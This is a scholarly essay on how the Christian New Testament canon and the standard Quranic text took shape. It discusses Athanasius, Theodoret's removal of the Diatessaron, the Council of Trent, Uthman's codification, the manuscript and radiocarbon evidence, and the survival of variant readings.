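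The Ethiopian church traditionally counts eighty-one books in the whole Bible. One way of reaching that number adds eight books of church order to the usual twenty-seven in the New Testament, for a total of thirty-five. Most churches eventually agreed on the twenty-seven, but this took several centuries and the agreement was never complete.

### Apostles, orthodoxy and use

Historians usually infer three criteria from what early Christians wrote about their books, though no ancient council published these criteria as a test. A book should come from an apostle or an apostle's companion, agree with the faith the churches had received, and be in wide use. Bruce Metzger's *The Canon of the New Testament* (1987), a standard history, gives these three. Grant's list is much the same but adds historical authenticity.

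Sometimes a criterion clearly guided a decision. Serapion at first allowed the Gospel of Peter without reading it through, but changed his mind when he read it and found teachings he thought false. The Muratorian list excludes the Shepherd from public reading in church because Hermas had lived too late. Tertullian, a North African writer of about 200, reports that a presbyter in Asia lost his office after admitting that he had written the story of Paul and Thecla, now part of the Acts of Paul, out of love for the apostle.

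Alexandrian scholars valued the letter to the Hebrews first and then looked for ways to connect it with Paul. The letter is anonymous, and they noticed that its Greek is unlike his. One suggested that Luke had translated it from a Hebrew original by Paul. Origen, the leading Christian scholar of the third century, thought the ideas were Paul's and the style someone else's, and said that only God knew who the writer was.

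African synods of 393 and 397 accepted thirteen letters of Paul and then, "of the same, one to the Hebrews", apparently because they were reluctant to count fourteen. A council at Carthage listed fourteen in 419, and Grant says nobody discussed the question after that. The churches had accepted Hebrews before they agreed on who wrote it, so Paul's name served mainly to justify a choice they had already made.

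A book could also fail the test of authorship and stay in the canon, as Revelation did. Dionysius, a third-century bishop of Alexandria, compared its style, vocabulary and thought with those of the Gospel of John and concluded that the apostle had not written both. He attributed Revelation to another John but was willing to keep it in the canon.

The letter known as 1 Clement was left out, although it was early and orthodox and both Clement of Alexandria and Origen believed that its author was a companion of Paul. The criteria worked better for excluding books than for explaining why the others were included. Christians applied them mainly to books they were already unsure about, and there is little sign that anyone outside circles like Marcion's ever tested Matthew or Romans this way.

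### Did the church recognise the canon or make it?

Metzger held that the church recognised the canon and did not create it. He thought Christian readers came to see that certain books had an authority of their own, and that councils later confirmed the result. He called the New Testament a collection of authoritative books rather than an authoritative collection of books. Many Christians understand their canon this way.

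The claim is partly theological. Historians can show that Christians were quoting Romans long before any bishop listed it. They can't show that the reason was a quality any faithful reader would have felt in it, and Marcion's followers presumably felt the same quality in his edition of Luke.

Barton makes the historical part of the case without relying on the theological part. He argues that bishops in the fourth century did little more than acknowledge decisions that Christians had made in the second. He is answering the theory, popularised by Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code*, that the bishops picked the present gospels and suppressed the rest. Anyone who accepts that theory would have to suppose that editors had rewritten a whole series of earlier writers to make them quote the chosen books.

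This is convincing about the gospels, Acts and most of Paul's letters, which make up most of the New Testament, but less so about the rest. Barton describes doubt about only a few marginal cases, such as 2 and 3 John, whereas Grant's survey shows whole regions without Revelation and several of the shorter letters. In those regions, Athanasius's list went beyond what everyone already accepted.

The leading case on the other side starts from what Athanasius stood to gain from a closed list. Brakke (1994), in *Canon Formation and Social Conflict in Fourth-Century Egypt*, describes three competing forms of Christianity. Some Christians belonged to study groups led by charismatic teachers, and others to the Melitians, a church that had broken with the bishops of Alexandria and centred its worship on the martyrs. Athanasius led the official church, which had parishes and imperial backing. Brakke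 argues that a closed list, together with an approved way of interpreting it, was an important step in establishing that official church. A definite list helped a bishop who wanted to stop teachers who relied on personal insight and could work with a loosely defined collection of books.

Much of the evidence is in the Coptic text of Athanasius's letter, which preserves much more than the Greek excerpt containing the lists. Most studies of the canon use only the Greek excerpt, as Brakke (2010) points out in *A New Fragment of Athanasius's Thirty-Ninth Festal Letter*. In the Coptic text, Athanasius accuses the Melitians of boasting about their apocryphal books, cites Jesus's warning to his disciples not to let people call them teachers, and answers the objection that Paul himself had quoted an apocryphal work. The people who raised that objection evidently had a serious case for reading more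 widely. Brakke reports that many scholars have accepted his own argument, though he concedes that he used the label "Arians" too loosely for the teachers Athanasius opposed.

Brakke explains well why Athanasius wanted to close the list. His explanation does not require that Athanasius chose the twenty-seven books to suit himself, and the evidence does not suggest that he did. Origen had accepted Revelation and all seven of the shorter letters more than a century earlier, although he mentioned doubts about James, Jude and 2 Peter. Athanasius says he is reminding his readers of what they already know, which was true for most of the list, although a bishop in a dispute would have reason to say so anyway.

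Athanasius changed the status of the books left out of the New Testament more than that of the books included. Clement of Alexandria had regarded the Teaching of the Apostles as scripture, but Athanasius classed it as reading for beginners. Jude had quoted Enoch, and Grant says that Christian writers often treated such apocalypses as authoritative until the middle of the third century, but Athanasius condemned apocryphal books altogether.

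Athanasius had limited means of enforcing this and threatened no penalty in his letter. Theodore, who headed a large federation of Egyptian monasteries, had the letter translated into Coptic for his monks, so it reached people who might have owned the condemned books. In 1945, villagers near Nag Hammadi, not far from some of those monasteries, found a buried jar of ancient codices that included the Gospel of Thomas. Some scholars have suggested that monks hid the books because of the letter. This is a reasonable guess, but no ancient writer says so, and we do not know who owned the books.

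### Books burned and books replaced

Some Roman emperors ordered books burned. Diocletian, who persecuted Christians, ordered their scriptures burned in 303. A generation later, Constantine's *Part of an edict against Arius and his followers* ordered the burning of everything by Arius, an Alexandrian priest who taught that God the Son was a created being. Anyone caught hiding one of Arius's writings was to be put to death. Constantine wanted nothing left "even to remind anyone of him". Older scholarship dates the edict to about 333. The same two officials delivered the edict and Constantine's letter *Emperor Constantine to Arius*, and an editorial note to the letter prefers a date of 325 for the edict, soon after the Council of Nicaea.

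The Council of Nicaea also condemned one of Arius's books, the *Thalia*. The church historian Socrates, whose account the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter reprints, calls its style "loose and dissolute". The *Thalia* survives only in extracts, most of them in the works of Athanasius, who quoted it to refute it and also preserved the order to burn it.

The Council of Nicaea's surviving rules do not include a list of biblical books, though people sometimes cite these events as proof that Constantine and the council fixed the Bible by force. Nobody was proposing the *Thalia* as scripture, either. Arius and his opponents quoted largely the same scriptures and disagreed about what they meant. The order shows that an emperor was willing to kill people over a book, which would have discouraged anyone from owning a heretical work of any kind, but it did not decide which gospels Christians read.

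Constantine also asked Eusebius for fifty Bibles for the churches of Constantinople. These Bibles might have done more than the burning to spread a particular list, but we do not know which books they contained.

A century later in Syria, a bishop did remove a gospel from his churches: the Diatessaron, a single narrative that Tatian had made by combining the four gospels. According to an encyclopedia published by Beth Mardutho, a Syriac studies institute, the work dates to shortly after 172 and held a leading place in the Syrian church until about 400, and churches still used it in worship into the early fifth century. For many of these Christians it was the gospel, and Ephrem, a major fourth-century theologian, wrote his gospel commentary on it. According to Syriac Orthodox Resources, a site on that church's tradition, the Syriac church treated it as authoritative until the fifth century.

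Theodoret became bishop of Cyrrhus in northern Syria in 423. He objected that Tatian had cut the genealogies and other passages that present Jesus as a descendant of David. In the translation McFall quotes in *Tatian's "Diatessaron"*, Theodoret says he found more than two hundred copies "held in respect in the churches in our parts", "collected and put away" all of them, and supplied the four gospels in their place. He does not say he destroyed the copies, though he may have, and modern accounts often say he did. He told Pope Leo in a letter that his diocese had eight hundred churches, so perhaps a quarter of them had been using the Diatessaron.

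In this case, bishops settled the canon by decree. Theodoret acted on his own authority against a book that, by his own account, orthodox congregations liked because it was short. Rabbula, the bishop of Edessa, had already ordered every church in his care to own and read the separate gospels. Theodoret's action is the closest Christian parallel to Uthman's destruction of Quran copies, though it covered only one diocese.

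The bishops succeeded, but slowly. The introduction to the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter's *The Diatessaron of Tatian* reports that scribes were still copying the work in Syriac in the ninth century and that someone translated it into Arabic in the eleventh. By then, copyists had gradually brought its wording closer to the Peshitta's. In the early fourteenth century, the Syriac scholar Abdisho praised Tatian for not adding a single saying of his own. No direct copy of the original survives, so scholars reconstruct it from translations and quotations.

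The four gospels had been standard in the Greek and Latin churches long before Theodoret, so he did not make them canonical for Christians in general. But Syrian bishops had their congregations adopt the four in place of the gospel they were already using, which would not have happened if use alone had settled the canon.

### The vote at Trent

The Catholic Church did not make its list of biblical books binding on all its members until 1546, when the Council of Trent put a curse on anyone who refused it. By then Martin Luther had moved Hebrews, James, Jude and Revelation to the back of his German New Testament. Lutherans also limited the Old Testament to the books that Jews accept. According to François in *The Council of Trent*, the council began with the sources of faith because Luther had claimed that scripture alone was sufficient. Its list agreed with one from the Council of Florence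 in 1442. Between twenty-six and thirty of the Catholic Church's roughly seven hundred bishops and archbishops attended the council's opening.

When the members of the Council of Trent voted one by one on 15 February 1546, they agreed unanimously to accept the usual books of the Bible. They divided over whether to add an anathema, a formal curse that cuts a person off from the church, against anyone who rejected those books. Metzger reports a vote of 24 to 15, with 16 abstentions, which people often take to mean that the Bible itself only narrowly passed. That vote was probably about the anathema, since Cardinal Madruzzo and fourteen bishops opposed adding it, which matches Metzger's fifteen votes. Metzger seems to have misdated the vote to 8 April, when the council issued its decree.

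The members also disagreed about whether to re-examine the evidence for the contested books. Cardinal del Monte, one of the pope's three representatives, thought the church should not reopen a question it had settled. His colleagues Cervini and Pole wanted to answer the objections. The council compromised on a private study that would stay out of the official record. Girolamo Seripando, the head of the Augustinian order, proposed separating the books that could prove doctrine from those that were only for edification, but almost no one supported him.

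The final decree required Catholics to accept the books whole, "as they have been used to be read in the Catholic Church". The bishops attached an anathema to the decree, but they also gave long use as a ground for the list. Protestants rejected the council's authority and its longer Old Testament but kept the same twenty-seven New Testament books.

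## How Uthman's codification fixed the text of the Quran

The Quran's text looks much more like one fixed by decree. Muslim historians credit the standard text to Uthman, date his order to within about six years of 645, and report that he had other copies burned. All but one of the known early manuscripts have the same text. Some historians still doubt that Uthman was responsible, because the accounts were written long after his reign and because a governor under the later caliph Abd al-Malik took similar measures around 700.

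### The commission and the burning order

The best-known account comes from two hadith collected by al-Bukhari, who died in 870. Hadith are reports of what Muhammad and his companions said and did. Both of these hadith go back to al-Zuhri, a scholar who died in 742.

In the first report, many men who knew the Quran by heart died in battle soon after Muhammad's death. Umar, later the second caliph, persuaded the first caliph, Abu Bakr, to have the revelations written down in one place. Abu Bakr gave the task to Zayd ibn Thabit, a young man from Medina who had been one of Muhammad's scribes. Zayd collected the text from palm bark, parchment, thin white stones and "the hearts of men". According to another early source, he refused to write any verse without two witnesses. Abu Bakr kept the result, and Muslims went on reciting as their teachers had taught them.

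In the second report, troops from Syria and Iraq were fighting together in Armenia and Azerbaijan when a commander named Hudhayfa noticed that they recited the Quran differently. They had learned it from different companions, who had settled in different towns as teachers. Hudhayfa begged Uthman to act before Muslims disagreed about their book as Jews and Christians had about theirs. Uthman borrowed Zayd's sheets from Umar's daughter Hafsa and appointed Zayd and three men of Quraysh, Muhammad's tribe, to copy them. If the three disagreed with Zayd, they were to follow the dialect of Quraysh. Uthman then returned the sheets, sent a copy to every province, and ordered people to burn all other Quranic writings, whole or partial.

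*The ʿUthmānic Codex* (Khatib and Khan 2022), a defence of the traditional account for Muslim readers, dates the commission to about 645. It relies partly on a sermon in which Uthman complains that people are quarrelling over the Quran only thirteen (or fifteen) years after the Prophet's death. Other historians prefer 650 or 651. The sources also disagree on the number of master copies. Van Putten thinks the lowest number, four, is the most likely. One stayed in Medina and the others went to Syria and to the Iraqi cities of Basra and Kufa.

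Al-Zuhri died about ninety years after these events. The historian Nicolai Sinai, in *When did the consonantal skeleton of the Quran reach closure?*, accepts that the reports are at least as old as al-Zuhri but suspects that al-Zuhri was open to pressure from the Umayyad dynasty, to which Uthman belonged. Sinai accepts that Uthman issued an official text and destroyed competing copies, but suspends judgment on the rest, including Hudhayfa's warning and Hafsa's sheets. This position seems right, because the story gives each of the first three caliphs a part in preserving the Quran, which is a little too convenient.

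### Consent and refusal

Sunni scholars have defended Uthman by arguing that he prevented a split and that the companions agreed with him. In a report that Khatib and Khan cite from the ninth-century historian Ibn Shabba, Uthman tells the people of Medina that some Muslims are boasting that their reading is better than others', and that this is close to unbelief. He proposes to unite everyone on one written text, and they reply, "Excellent is your opinion". Another early historian, Sayf ibn Umar, reports that Ali, Muhammad's cousin and the fourth caliph, defended the burning of the other copies. Ali said that Uthman did it in front of the other companions, who had already endorsed his plan.

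Uthman's codification raised a theological difficulty. Muhammad reportedly said that the angel Gabriel had taught him the Quran in seven *ahruf*, or modes of recitation, and if God had allowed all seven, it was unclear what right Uthman had to drop any. Al-Tabari (d. 923) and many later scholars thought that Uthman kept only one. They explained the others as a concession to Arab tribes who could not read, which the community no longer needed once it caused confusion. Other scholars held that the bare rasm left room for more than one mode. On al-Tabari's view, Uthman both corrected mistakes and chose one legitimate form of the text over others for the sake of unity.

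The speeches about consent may well be later inventions. But Sinai, following Gregor Schoeler, argues that nobody would have defended Uthman for burning Qurans unless people had accused him of it. The speeches are therefore better evidence that he burned the copies than that everyone approved of the burning.

At least one companion, Ibn Masud, is said to have refused. He was among the earliest converts and taught the Quran in Kufa. According to a report in al-Tirmidhi's ninth-century hadith collection, he was angry that the work had gone to Zayd, who had not been born when Ibn Masud became a Muslim, and he told the people of Iraq to hide their copies. This report also comes through al-Zuhri, who adds that other leading companions disapproved of what Ibn Masud said. Sayf says everyone abandoned their own versions for Uthman's except some people in Kufa, who kept Ibn Masud's reading.

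Kara (2024), in *The Integrity of the Qurʼan*, suggests a political reason for the choice of Zayd. Zayd was junior to Muhammad's three other main scribes, Ali, Ibn Masud and Ubayy ibn Kab, who all had their own written Qurans. Kara thinks the caliphs may have passed them over because collecting the word of God would have given them still more prestige. This is plausible but an inference. Khatib and Khan have a simpler explanation, that Zayd knew the whole Quran by heart, had written it down for Muhammad, and had done the job once before. They also cite a report that puts Ubayy on a larger commission of twelve, although by some accounts he was already dead.

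Shii accounts begin with Ali, whom Shiis regard as Muhammad's rightful successor. According to these accounts, he stayed at home after Muhammad's death until he had compiled his own copy of the Quran, which the community then rejected. Like Sunnis, most Shiis nevertheless accept the Uthmanic text as a faithful record of Muhammad's preaching.

From the eighth century, some Muslims claimed that verses had gone missing after Muhammad died. In some Shii reports, the Mahdi, a figure who will return before the end of time to bring justice, will teach people the correct Quran. Sunni reports also described missing verses. In the best known, Umar says in a sermon that the Quran once contained a verse on stoning. Kara argues that the Shii claims grew out of these Sunni reports. Umar's sermon also described how Abu Bakr became caliph, so it circulated among Shiis in Iraq, some of whom badly wanted a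 verse that named Ali as Muhammad's successor. Kara finds that some Shiis reworked Sunni reports and used forged chains of transmission to attribute them to their own imams.

These Shiis accused the early caliphs of leaving something out. If they knew that someone other than Uthman had issued the standard text, they had every reason to say so, but they did not.

### Four copies with one ancestor

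Historians can test part of this account without trusting any of the reports. When a scribe makes a slip, copies descended from his manuscript are likely to repeat it, so shared slips show which manuscripts belong to the same branch. These groupings form a consistent family tree if each scribe copied from a single manuscript, but they will contradict one another if scribes combined several manuscripts or if the texts have no common written source.

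Medieval Muslim scholars listed small differences between the official copies of Syria, Medina, Basra and Kufa. In 2004, the historian Michael Cook worked out how these differences were distributed. Van Putten gives the totals and some examples:

| Places | One form | Other form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Syria | Medina, Basra, Kufa | "He saved you" or "we saved you" |
| 13 | Syria, Medina | Basra, Kufa | Two forms of the verb "enjoined" in 2:132 |
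| 6 | Kufa | Syria, Medina, Basra | "He saves us" or "you save us" in 6:63 |

The differences between the four copies place them in a line, in the order Syria, Medina, Basra, Kufa. The Syrian copy differs from the Medinan in sixteen places, the Medinan from the Basran in thirteen, and the Basran from the Kufan in six. These differences add up along the line, so the Syrian and Kufan copies differ in all thirty-five places.

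The thirteen places where the copies divide two against two are the real test. Syria could in principle have sided with Medina, with Basra or with Kufa. In all thirteen places it sided with Medina. If the pairings had been random and independent, the chance of all thirteen coming out the same way would have been

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{12} = \tfrac{1}{531{,}441}.$$

That rules out coincidence, but someone could still have invented the differences. Cook argues that medieval Muslim scholars had no theory of manuscript family trees, so anyone making up differences between the cities' copies would have had no reason to make them fit one. He concludes that the lists must preserve real differences between copies that descended from a single original.

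The line does not show which copy came first. Van Putten draws four possible trees, each starting from a different city. A lost original somewhere along one of the three links would add three more. Medina is the natural guess, since the commission worked there, but the lists cannot confirm it. They show that even the official copies were not identical, although most differences look like minor copying errors.

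A more serious weakness is that the surviving lists date from centuries after Uthman, so they might describe a group of related manuscripts that had nothing to do with him. Yasin Dutton therefore checked two very early manuscripts, now divided mainly between London, Paris and St Petersburg. Both had the forms that the lists give for Syria and none of the forms specific to the other cities.

In *On the Regionality of Quranic Codices*, Sidky went further and used biologists' statistical methods for reconstructing the descent of species to compare thirty early manuscripts, without relying on the medieval lists. Each manuscript agreed much more with one region than with the others, and the resulting tree matched Cook's. Some early codices in Istanbul do not fit any one city's list, so the lists are an unreliable guide to where a manuscript came from. This is a smaller problem for the argument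 that the manuscripts share a common ancestor, because a later scribe could easily have consulted copies from two regions.

### Two ways to spell "grace"

Van Putten (2019), in *"The Grace of God" as evidence for a written Uthmanic archetype*, made a second argument from spelling. The Quran has twenty-three phrases such as "the grace of God" or "the grace of your Lord". In the old spelling, the Arabic word for "grace" in these phrases can end in either of two letters without changing the meaning. The standard text uses the two spellings about equally often, with one in 5:11, for example, and the other in 5:20.

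Van Putten looked up these places in fourteen early manuscripts and found almost complete agreement about which spelling goes where. Suppose instead that every scribe had chosen freely, as if by tossing a coin. Two scribes would then agree at any one place half the time. The chance that two complete copies would agree at all twenty-three is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{23} = \tfrac{1}{8{,}388{,}608},$$

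or about once in 8.4 million cases.

Most of the manuscripts are fragments, however, and the smallest has only seven leaves. Two fragments that overlap at eight of the places would agree at all eight by chance once in 256 cases. If they overlap at only three, they would agree at all three by chance once in eight cases, which is too often for the agreement to prove anything.

Comparing many fragments at once makes the case strong again. Eight of the manuscripts preserve the phrase in 16:114. If eight scribes each chose between two spellings by tossing a coin, they would all agree at a given place once in 128 cases, and at three such places about once in two million.

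The manuscripts disagree in a few places. In 16:114, one of the eight has a different spelling from the other seven. In 37:57, four manuscripts have one spelling, while two others and the standard modern edition, printed in Cairo in 1924, have the other. Van Putten thinks the four preserve the original. He sets aside one further disagreement because a much later scribe wrote the page it is on. These exceptions make the exact odds less impressive, but there are far fewer of them than there would be if scribes had chosen their spellings freely.

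Coin-tossing is also a crude model of how scribes choose spellings. Two scribes who always preferred the same spelling would agree everywhere without sharing a source, but these manuscripts use both spellings. A rule could explain the mixture, but the obvious one, that the spelling depends on the next word, fails because both spellings occur before "God" and before "Lord". Another word, for "the leading men", shows the same kind of agreement. It has an unusual spelling in four of its sixteen places, and every early manuscript van Putten examined has it in the same four. There are 1,820 ways to choose four places out of sixteen. Three of the four are in the same chapter, so some of this agreement might come from habit, but it would be odd for so many scribes to share that habit.

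The simplest explanation is that the scribes copied by eye from manuscripts that went back to one written original. Dictation would not have preserved the pattern, because a listener could not hear which letter to write. Although Muslims also learned the Quran by heart, the scribes did not write it down from memory.

Neither Cook's argument nor van Putten's shows who produced the original. John Burton argued in 1977 that Muhammad compiled the Quran himself, and Kara dates its basic form to before Umar became caliph in 634. Van Putten concedes that his evidence cannot rule out a standard text older than Uthman. To rule out one later than Uthman, we need to know the age of the manuscripts.

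### Uthman or Abd al-Malik?

In 1977, John Wansbrough proposed the most radical late date for the Quran's final form, around 800 or later, after applying the methods of biblical criticism to the text and its early commentaries. Cook and Patricia Crone argued in the same year for a date in the eighth century. Few scholars now accept Wansbrough's date, since some manuscripts are clearly older.

The more serious alternative to Uthman's codification is that Abd al-Malik, who reigned from 685 to 705, fixed the text together with al-Hajjaj, his governor in Iraq. Two scholars proposed this in the 1910s, and Alfred-Louis de Prémare revived it in the early 2000s. In one version, which Sinai calls the "emergent canon model", the Quran had taken a recognisable form by 660, but people continued to revise it until about 700. Sinai tested the idea at length and found that it was possible but that none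 of the evidence required it.

In *Creating the Qur'an* (2022), Stephen Shoemaker credits Abd al-Malik and al-Hajjaj with the Quran's final composition, which goes much further than revision. He argues that this happened after Muslims had absorbed religious traditions from the peoples they conquered in Syria and Iraq. The date affects how much of the Quran goes back to Muhammad, but whether the caliph was Uthman or Abd al-Malik, a ruler fixed the wording by decree and suppressed the alternatives.

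There is good evidence that al-Hajjaj played some part in fixing the text. Islamic sources report that he sent copies of the Quran to cities and towns, and that he had inspectors destroy copies that disagreed with Uthman's text and pay the owners sixty dirhams. One source lists eleven passages that he changed, mostly by a single letter. Two Christian texts accuse him of rewriting the whole book. The inscriptions in the Dome of the Rock, which Abd al-Malik completed in Jerusalem in 691 or 692, also contain Quranic phrases that differ somewhat from the standard text.

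Sinai thinks all this fits the traditional account at least as well. The inscriptions may adapt the Quran to their setting. One changes God's "I" to "he", which matches the quotation before it. The Christian authors were writing polemics, so they had reason to exaggerate. The report about the inspectors fits poorly with the late date, since it implies that people already knew a text as Uthman's. Al-Hajjaj may have been promoting that text in a clearer edition, with more of the consonants dotted.

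Chase Robinson, a biographer of Abd al-Malik, argues that Abd al-Malik was better placed than Uthman to impose a text. Uthman was unpopular in many places and had few means of coercion. He issued no coins in his own name and put up few buildings or inscriptions. Abd al-Malik had a stronger state and a clear interest in presenting himself as an Islamic ruler. This is a good reason to doubt that Uthman could impose his text everywhere, but it does not show that he failed to produce one.

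Crone later made a subtler argument, from law, that the Quran became an authoritative book only around the time of Abd al-Malik. Early Muslim jurists sometimes ignored its plain instructions. They prescribed stoning for fornication, although the Quran prescribes flogging, and they rejected written documents as proof, although it tells people to put debts in writing. Yet if editors were still revising the Quran in Abd al-Malik's time, they would presumably have brought it into line with the law. Sinai suggests that most early Muslims knew the Quran as something to recite in worship and rarely consulted it for rules. His explanation is speculative, but the late date does not explain the conflict between the Quran and the law.

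Shoemaker's *Creating the Qur'an* correctly points out that the Islamic tradition contains more than one account of how the text came about. Fudge (2025), in *Scepticism as method in the study of Quranic origins*, agrees that the sources conflict but finds very little in them to support Shoemaker's alternative. Much depends on two ambiguous remarks. Abd al-Malik said that he had "collected" the Quran during Ramadan, using a verb that can also mean "memorised". Al-Hajjaj told an audience to compose the Quran as Gabriel had composed it. Shoemaker takes this as an instruction to editors, but al-Hajjaj said it while preaching from a pulpit.

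Shoemaker also draws on psychological research to argue that people could not have remembered the Quran accurately for decades. Fudge replies that this could just as well mean someone wrote it down early. He points out that the surviving variants are consistently small, which would be hard to explain if the text had changed drastically before Abd al-Malik's time.

The best literary argument that Uthman fixed the text is that his enemies credited him with it. Both the Shiis and the Kharijites, a rebel movement that condemned him for burning Qurans, did so. If the text really came from Abd al-Malik, he would have had to persuade groups that were fighting him to accept it and to believe it was fifty years old. Sinai admits that this is an argument from silence. We do not know how early the Shiis began to credit Uthman, and a successful official story can displace other memories. Still, it is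 hard to see why none of these groups would have remembered that an enemy caliph had recently rewritten their scripture.

### What radiocarbon dating adds

Parchment is made from animal skin, which stops taking in radioactive carbon when the animal dies. The carbon already in the skin keeps decaying, so a laboratory can measure how much is left to estimate when the animal died, though not when someone wrote on the parchment. Van Putten reports date ranges for several of his fourteen manuscripts, each with a probability of about 95 percent. The table below shows four of them. Its last column moves each range thirty-four years later, for a reason explained after the table.

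| Where the leaves are now | Range | 34 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo and Berlin (Qaf 47, Or. Fol. 4313) | 606–652 | 640–686 |
| Tübingen (Ma VI 165) | 649–675 | 683–709 |
| Paris and Leiden (Arabe 331, Or. 14.545) | 652–763 | 686–797 |
| Berlin and Paris (Wetzstein II 1913, Arabe 6087) | 662–765 | 696–799 |

All four follow the standard text. The date ranges for the first two end before Abd al-Malik became caliph. The last two could easily date from his reign or later, so they do not help to determine whether he or Uthman fixed the text.

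Shoemaker, in *Radiocarbon Dating and the Origins of the Qur’an*, warns against "scientism" and doubts that radiocarbon dating can settle the question. He has some grounds for caution. One Quran was finished in 1020, according to its closing note, but radiocarbon dating gave a range of 871 to 986, which is at least thirty-four years too early. If the radiocarbon date of the Tübingen manuscript were wrong by the same amount, the manuscript would come almost exactly from Abd al-Malik's reign.

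The one early manuscript with a different text is a reused parchment from Sanaa in Yemen. One test dated it to between 578 and 669. Another sample gave a range of 433 to 599, which ends before Muhammad began to preach.

A single radiocarbon date therefore cannot show whether the text was fixed under Uthman or Abd al-Malik, whose reigns were only about thirty years apart. The overall pattern of dates is more informative. Marx and Jocham (2019), in *Radiocarbon (14C) Dating of Qurʾān Manuscripts*, report that the method proved reliable on other texts of the period, including dated Arabic papyri. Four Quran fragments were also older than their handwriting had suggested. Even if corrected to be thirty-four years later, the dates of the Cairo and Berlin leaves would fall almost entirely before Abd al-Malik's reign. Anyone who dates the text to his reign would have to suppose that laboratories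 erred by more than this, or that scribes kept the parchment for decades before using it. The common ancestor of these manuscripts must also be older than any of them.

Uthman is therefore the most likely person to have ordered the standard text. The evidence is much weaker on whether anyone changed a few words afterwards. Sinai allows that someone may have corrected or added some passages as late as 700, and the manuscripts are too fragmentary to rule this out for every verse.

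Uthman evidently did not destroy all the other copies, since al-Hajjaj still needed to send out inspectors half a century later. Al-Hajjaj did not control the whole empire, and when he sent one of his copies to Egypt, the governor there took offence and commissioned his own. Sinai concludes that the standard text prevailed partly because Muslims accepted it without coercion, "from the bottom up". Uthman's order explains why there was a single standard text, but not, on its own, why nearly everyone eventually accepted it.

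## What became of the Quranic variants after the decree

Uthman's order to burn other copies of the Quran nearly eliminated rival manuscripts. Hundreds of old Quran manuscripts survive, and scholars know of only one whose text is not Uthman's. But Muslim scholars went on quoting wordings from the condemned copies for at least three centuries, in grammars, commentaries and legal arguments. People could also recite Uthman's consonantal text (rasm) in many different ways. Later scholars reduced that variety, mostly without destroying anything.

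### The Sanaa palimpsest

In the 1970s, sacks of Quran manuscripts were found above a false ceiling in the Great Mosque of Sanaa in Yemen. Thousands of the leaves had the standard text. One manuscript was a palimpsest, meaning someone had removed the first text and written another over it. Both texts are the Quran, but only the upper one is standard. The lower one has hundreds of differences and puts the chapters in another order. More leaves of the palimpsest later turned up in a second library at the mosque and at auctions, and van Putten puts the current total at eighty.

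Medieval writers reported the same kinds of difference in the companion codices, the written Qurans attributed to Muhammad's companions. No copy of these codices is known to survive, so until the discovery in Sanaa historians had only the reports. Behnam Sadeghi and his co-authors compared the reports with the palimpsest, and van Putten reproduces three of their examples:

| Passage | Standard text | Palimpsest | Reported companion codex |
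|---|---|---|---|
| 33:51, on Muhammad's wives | Pleased with "what you have given them" | Pleased with "what they had been given" | Ibn Masud: same as the palimpsest |
| 20:31–32, Moses on his brother | Strengthen me through him, and let him share my task | The two requests in the opposite order | Ubayy: same order as the palimpsest |
| 5:45, on retaliation | "We prescribed for them" | "We prescribed for the sons of Israel" | Ubayy: "God revealed to the sons of Israel" |

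The match at 5:45 is only partial. The palimpsest sometimes agrees with Ibn Masud and sometimes with Ubayy, so it is probably not a copy of either man's codex. Many of its other variants appear in no report, though they are of the same general kinds as the reported ones.

These matches count against the theory that later Muslims made up the companion codices. *The Case of variae lectiones in Classical Islamic Jurisprudence* (Shah 2016) describes John Burton's argument that jurists invented variants to support their own rulings and attributed them to companions. But even François Déroche, who is cautious about early dates, puts the lower text in the second half of the seventh century, well before the schools of law whose disputes supposedly produced the variants. A jurist inventing a wording a century later would probably not have matched one already in the palimpsest. This does not prove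 that every reported variant is genuine, but some are clearly old.

A few other manuscripts suggest that people obeyed Uthman only in part. Van Putten describes a nearly complete codex in Mashhad, Iran, that has the standard wording. Its chapters are now in the standard order too, but only because someone rearranged the book and rewrote parts of it. Morteza Karimi-Nia, who studied the codex, argues that its original order resembled the one reported for Ibn Masud. If he is right, its first owners accepted Uthman's wording but not his order of chapters.

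### Ibn Masud's text after the burning

Ibn Masud had taught in Kufa, where he reportedly told people to hide their copies. Harvey (2017), in *The Legal Epistemology of Qur'anic Variants*, finds that his version remained popular there for at least a century. Al-Farra, a Kufan grammarian who died about 822, says he had seen such codices. He sometimes comments on their spelling, which he could not have learned from hearing a recitation.

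According to Shah, al-Farra inspected a codex that had belonged to al-Harith ibn Suwayd, a member of Ibn Masud's circle. It had part of 48:26 in a different order. Someone had reportedly buried it in the time of al-Hajjaj, the governor whose inspectors destroyed non-standard copies around 700. If the story is true, whoever buried the codex either meant to save it or tried to get rid of it and failed.

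Most of the differences reported for Ibn Masud are small. In 18:16, which mentions what people worship besides God, his text has "other than God" where the standard text has "but God". In 3:43, his text reverses the order of the commands to Mary to bow and to prostrate herself. A few differences matter more. In 65:6, which requires men to house the wives they are divorcing, his text adds an instruction to provide for them.

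Van Putten warns that the reports cover only a tiny part of the Quran and may not be complete. According to Shah (2020) in *The Oxford Handbook of Qur’anic Studies*, Arthur Jeffery, who collected the reports in 1937, suspected that later scholars had kept only the variants that were useful for interpretation and close enough to orthodoxy. The palimpsest is the best check on this suspicion, because no later scholar selected its variants. They are much like the reported ones, which suggests that no radically different Quran was left out of the reports, though the palimpsest is only one incomplete manuscript.

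The number of variants attributed to a codex could also grow. Melchert notes that al-Maturidi, a theologian who died in Samarkand in about 944, cites almost sixty variants from the codex of Muhammad's widow Hafsa. Ibn Abi Dawud, who died in 928 and wrote the main surviving book on such codices, names only one variant from it. Uthman's commission supposedly worked from sheets that Hafsa owned, so this many differences are hard to explain unless she had another copy or the attributions are wrong.

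### Counting the citations

One way to trace Ibn Masud's text is to count how often later scholars name him. Kinga Dévényi counted 411 mentions of him in al-Farra's commentary, almost three times as many as of anyone else. Melchert compares her figure with his own counts for other scholars, assuming that people cite most often the authorities they consider most important.

| Scholar | Died | Times he names Ibn Masud | Ibn Masud's rank | Most-cited reader |
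|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Farra | About 822 | 411 | 1st | Ibn Masud |
| Al-Akhfash | About 830 | 11 | 1st | Ibn Masud |
| Qutrub | About 840 | 50 | 10th | Abu Amr (538) |
| Al-Tabari | 923 | 28 | 6th | Al-Hasan al-Basri (48) |
| Al-Zajjaj | About 923 | 4 | Joint 8th | Abu Amr (22) |
| Al-Nahhas, on the Quran's meanings | 950 | 47 | 2nd | Ibn Abbas (48) |
| Al-Nahhas, on its grammar | 950 | 157 | 10th | Al-Kisai (460) |

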